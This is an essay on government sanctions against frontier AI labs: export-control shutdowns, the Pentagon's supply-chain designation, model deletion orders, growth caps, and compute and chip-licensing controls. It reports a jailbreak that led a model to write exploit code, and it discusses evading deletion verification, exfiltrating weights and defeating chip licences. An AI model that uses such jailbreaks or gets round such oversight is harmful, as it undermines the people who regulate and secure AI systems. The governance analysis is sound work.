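The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the government had begged the company for hours to cooperate. Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that it had received only verbal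 evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

Anthropic later tested the claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested could write the same exploit, even Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws.

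If Anthropic is right, r was close to 1 for this danger from the first day, even though nobody had changed jobs, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used another model. The government seems to have been more worried that a better jailbreak would unlock the full abilities of Mythos 5, which no competitor matched. For that danger r was close to 0, and taking the models offline removed it for 18 days.

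Anthropic made concessions to get the models back. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says this blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, computing power for joint research, and help writing a voluntary industry standard. Not all of this resulted from the order, because Anthropic was already doing some of the work.

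The voluntary testing scheme had begun only ten days before the letter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the scheme (S&P Global, 2026). The June order therefore probably made later requests to delay a release more credible.

### Whether the order was lawful and fair

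The shutdown shows that the US government can quickly get a model switched off when the lab is American, hosts the model itself and obeys. It does not show whether Commerce had the authority to order this or used that authority fairly.

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department tell one company, without notice or a public rule, that it needs a licence because an item might end up with a foreign military-intelligence service. Lawyers call such a notification an "is informed" letter.

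Using these powers to stop people from using a model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it.

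Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that access might amount to handing over the technology, since a foreign lab can question a model thousands of times and train its own on the answers. But the regulations don't treat sharing the finished, machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Copying a model through its answers is more laborious, so it is hard to see why that should count. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns named countries such as China and Russia, while the order covered Canadian customers as well as Chinese ones.

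Rozenshtein thought the legal case was at least plausible. Weights fit the definition of controlled technology best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them alone would affect few people besides the company's foreign staff. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, before the courts had settled these questions.

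The procedure is harder to defend. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't formally reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require them to. Anthropic had no hearing and at first saw no written evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration had created the worst kind of licensing regime, one that applies after release and has no published threshold. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were responding to a danger or acting on a grudge. This uncertainty weakens deterrence, because a lab has little reason to improve its safeguards if it thinks the government will punish it for something else.

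### Revenue, staff and rivals

The order slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but growth soon recovered, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, because the company would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice. Anthropic did warn investors in its prospectus that similar measures could happen again and damage its reputation among customers, partners and employees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

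There is no public sign that researchers left because of the order. John Jumper announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic while Fable 5 was offline, though he had probably decided earlier. The shutdown lasted 18 days, which is hardly long enough to change jobs, and staff had good reason to expect it to end. A six-month ban might have led some to leave, especially foreign employees. A French researcher locked out of Mythos 5 could have joined OpenAI and worked on its best model immediately.

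Even that might not have been safe. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at every US lab from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. The June letter revived fears of such a ban. If officials imposed one, foreign researchers could escape it only by leaving the country, and no American regulator would supervise their next project.

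Rivals don't seem to have gained much from the order itself. OpenAI won business customers from Anthropic later in the year, but the Financial Times article attributes this to a strong new model at a lower price. The government was also delaying OpenAI's releases in June with reviews that the company called unsustainable.

Much of the collateral damage was abroad. British hospitals and companies lost access to a model they were testing, as the former armed forces minister Al Carns complained, and politicians in several countries called for AI systems that Washington couldn't switch off. Each further week of the ban would have strengthened their case. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. A threat to switch off a model for a few weeks is therefore more credible than a threat to switch it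 off for a year.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. Anthropic's terms ruled out use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

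President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The order also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

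This order also targeted a product, though only for one group of customers, and the Pentagon could enforce it alone. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The order was a weak punishment. The contract was worth about 0.3% of Anthropic's current annual revenue, and Anthropic reached its $965 billion valuation two months after the designation. Anthropic told investors that contractors might also drop Claude from their civilian work, which would do more damage.

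Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two separate laws. It has won one case and lost the other:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August | Federal district court in San Francisco | The judge found one designation illegal, as retaliation that violated Anthropic's freedom of speech |
| 25 September | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. | Judges Katsas and Rao upheld the other designation under a 2018 law on procurement security; Judge Henderson dissented |
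| 13 October | Same appeals court | Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case |

The appeals court's majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude's continued use. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority's reading gives the Secretary almost unlimited power over any contractor, even one that has shown no hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's words point to narrower threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse expected it to grant the petition because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases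 since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The designation punished Anthropic for keeping a safety limit, so it is poor evidence of how staff would react to a sanction for breaking one. Employees at rival labs mostly took Anthropic's side. Nearly one thousand at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure, and more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court brief. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon. Some users also began boycotting ChatGPT (Shah, 2026, *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow*).

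No comparable protest or wave of departures at Anthropic became public. A sanction that staff consider unjust may help a lab keep and recruit people, even if it reduces sales.

### Orders to delete a model

A lab that switches a model off still has the weights on its servers and could go on using them in secret. A deletion order is meant to prevent that. The FTC has made several companies destroy models they had built with unlawfully obtained data, so that they couldn't keep benefiting from the violation. It first did so in 2019 with Cambridge Analytica, which had already gone bankrupt.

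Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos and every model or algorithm it had developed with them, and to confirm this to the FTC in a sworn statement.

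The order probably did little harm to the business. The company, by then called Paravision, had closed the app in 2020. It said it had launched a replacement model that September, months before the settlement, without data from Ever's users. Its staff still knew how to build face-recognition software, so they only needed other photos to train a new model.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. In 2022 the government accused WW of collecting children's data without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and destroy any models it had built with them. Losing the models was a minor loss for WW because it didn't sell models.

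Both orders depended on how the companies had obtained or kept their data. The FTC couldn't use the same argument against a lab that had obtained and kept its data lawfully but built a dangerous model. A lab that had trained on data it had promised not to use would be closer to these cases.

Having to delete a model would hurt a frontier lab more if its staff also left. A team that remembered how it had trained the model could repeat the training run in a few months. Without that team, the lab might be unable to rebuild the model, while the same people could make a similar one at a rival. Deletion and departures together would therefore hurt the owners much more than either would alone.

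The regulator would also have trouble confirming that the weights were gone. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Someone could copy it over a fast office network, at 10 gigabits a second, in under half an hour. The lab may have backups in several countries, and its cloud provider or business partners may have copies.

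An inspector can prove that one machine no longer holds the weights, for example by filling its whole storage with random data and checking that the machine can return all of it, but no inspection can rule out a copy on another machine. Access logs help by showing who copied what before the order, but only if the lab kept them honestly. The FTC therefore relied on a sworn statement, which makes lying a crime but doesn't help regulators detect it.

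Job mobility may help the regulator enforce these orders. If twenty people know about a hidden copy of a model, any of them might move to a rival and no longer have a reason to protect the old employer. A lab that wanted to cheat would have to keep the secret among a few loyal people, who would have trouble using the model for anything valuable.

### The cap on Wells Fargo's growth

A regulator can also let a company keep what it has but forbid it to grow. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, imposed this restriction on Wells Fargo on 2 February 2018. Under pressure to meet sales targets, Wells Fargo staff had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised.

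The order limited Wells Fargo's total assets to their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still accept deposits and make loans, but to expand one business it had to shrink another. The Fed measured the limit as an average over two quarters, so a single busy week wouldn't put the bank in breach. The cap had no end date. To have it lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans for better oversight and risk management that satisfied the Fed, carry them out and pass an independent review.

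This took more than seven years. In 2021 another regulator fined the bank $250 million, partly because it was still too slow to fix its problems. The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after deciding that the bank had met the conditions.

The cap on Wells Fargo's assets cost the bank far more than an ordinary fine would have. Bank of America's assets grew by 43% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo's fell slightly. If Wells Fargo had grown as quickly, it would have had about $860 billion more in assets by the end of 2024. At a 1% return, those assets would have earned it about $8.6 billion more in profit a year. This estimate is rough because Wells Fargo might have grown more slowly than Bank of America even without the cap.

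Customers and the wider economy suffered much less, because other banks could lend instead. In April 2020, when the pandemic made this less certain, the Fed exempted emergency loans to small businesses from the cap. The Fed could keep the cap for seven years partly because it could make such adjustments whenever the harm to others grew.

Wells Fargo's workforce shrank from about 263,000 to 217,000 over the same period, mainly because new managers were cutting costs, and departures never threatened the bank's survival. Its bankers could do roughly the same jobs under the cap as before.

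Freezing a frontier lab's compute would slowly drive its researchers to rivals, an effect that revoking its licence would have at once. Suppose its rivals tripled their compute every year. After one year, a rival that started with the same amount would have three times as much as the frozen lab, and after two years nine times as much. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so the best of them would have a growing reason to leave.

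A gentler cap could let the lab add compute to serve customers but not to train larger models, or let its compute grow at half the industry's rate. Either would keep most of the pressure on the owners. A short list of conditions for lifting the cap would also help, since researchers are more likely to stay if they can see how and when it will end.

### Limits on computing power

Most proposals to control AI through hardware start from the fact that chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies make the best chips. A regulator can count chips, and whoever controls them can deny them to others, but neither is possible with an idea in a researcher's head.

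A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, since each chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the run costs roughly $140 million. Researchers who had just left a sanctioned lab couldn't do this unnoticed, because they would have to rent the chips from one of a few large cloud companies.

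However, almost none of the instruments that exist today would apply to an American lab:

| Instrument | Status | Could it limit a sanctioned US lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips | In force | Not at home, since they cover exports |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Commerce proposed them in January 2024, for foreign customers only | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026 | No, it concerns foreign users |
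| Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Yes, including its research |
| An order telling cloud companies to cut off a lab | No frontier safety law provides for it | Yes, except in data centres the lab owns |
| Chips that need a renewable licence to run | Design only | Yes, for chips with this feature |

A supply ban would stop an American lab from getting more chips, but the lab could keep using the ones it already has. The ban on American supplies to ZTE showed how quickly a company can stop operating without chips, but ZTE was a foreign company that had to import them.

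Cutting off a lab's cloud service would work within hours, and several labs depend on a handful of providers. But these providers have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and both develop competing models. A provider might resist an order that would take away a big customer and reduce the value of its stake in the lab, or it might welcome one that hurt a rival. Amazon's part in the June order shows how awkward such a conflict can be, even if its researchers were only reporting what they had found. The regulator should therefore make the decision itself, and the provider should only carry it out.

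Time-limited licences would remove the need to rely on the provider. In the version that Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) describe in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a security module on each chip checks for a valid licence. It would work roughly like this:

1. The regulator, or the manufacturer on its behalf, issues a digitally signed licence for one particular chip and a set amount of computing.
2. The chip verifies the signature and counts down as it works.
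3. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

The regulator could stop a lab by not renewing the licences for its chips. Each licence could be delivered on a memory stick, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection or have to report what its owner was doing. A lab that moved its chips to another country would still need the next licence.

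Parts of a chip licensing system already exist. Many chips run only software signed by the manufacturer, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by paying. But no AI chip on the market has a government licence built in, and Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in 2025. Anyone who stole the signing key could license any chip, and an attacker who learned to block renewals could disable chips at hospitals and power companies as well as at the labs. Owners would also have physical control of their chips, and years to look for ways to tamper with them.

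Licensing only new chips would leave another gap, because all the computing capacity that existed when the rule began would remain unlicensed. If the world's AI computing capacity tripled each year, those older chips would still make up a ninth of the total after two years.

### Spare chips, better algorithms and copied weights

Limits on one lab's compute don't prevent its former staff from using another lab's. A rival with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could give them the 29,000 they need by setting aside 3% of its stock. To stop the project, the regulator would have to forbid that type of model at every lab. It would then need to check how rivals use their chips as well as how many they have. Checking use is much harder because a permitted training run looks much like a forbidden one from outside.

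A limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At the sixfold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimates, the run that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 4,800 in a year and 800 in two years. The rental cost would fall over those two years from $140 million to about $4 million, which a small start-up can afford. A regulator could lower its threshold each year, but the limit would then cover many more companies, most of them harmless.

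Many new methods also begin with experiments on a few chips. Compute limits would barely affect this work and would apply only when someone tried to use the results at full scale.

Someone who copies the weights largely avoids a limit on computing power, because running a trained model takes far less compute than training it. At one byte per parameter, eight Nvidia H200 chips could just hold a trillion-parameter model. The thief also wouldn't need the team that built the model, so a systems administrator with the right password would be a greater risk here than the lab's most admired researcher.

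An American rival would probably refuse stolen weights, since using them would be a crime and easy to prove from the files. A foreign government or criminal group wouldn't have that worry. A lab can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes would take 23 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice.

A regulator that wants to stop a model indefinitely could have the weights encrypted and the key split between itself and the lab, so that neither could run the model alone. Unlike deletion, this would let researchers study the model later or bring it back if it proved less dangerous than it seemed. Encryption would not recover copies already made, so the regulator would need to secure the weights before telling the lab's staff about the order.
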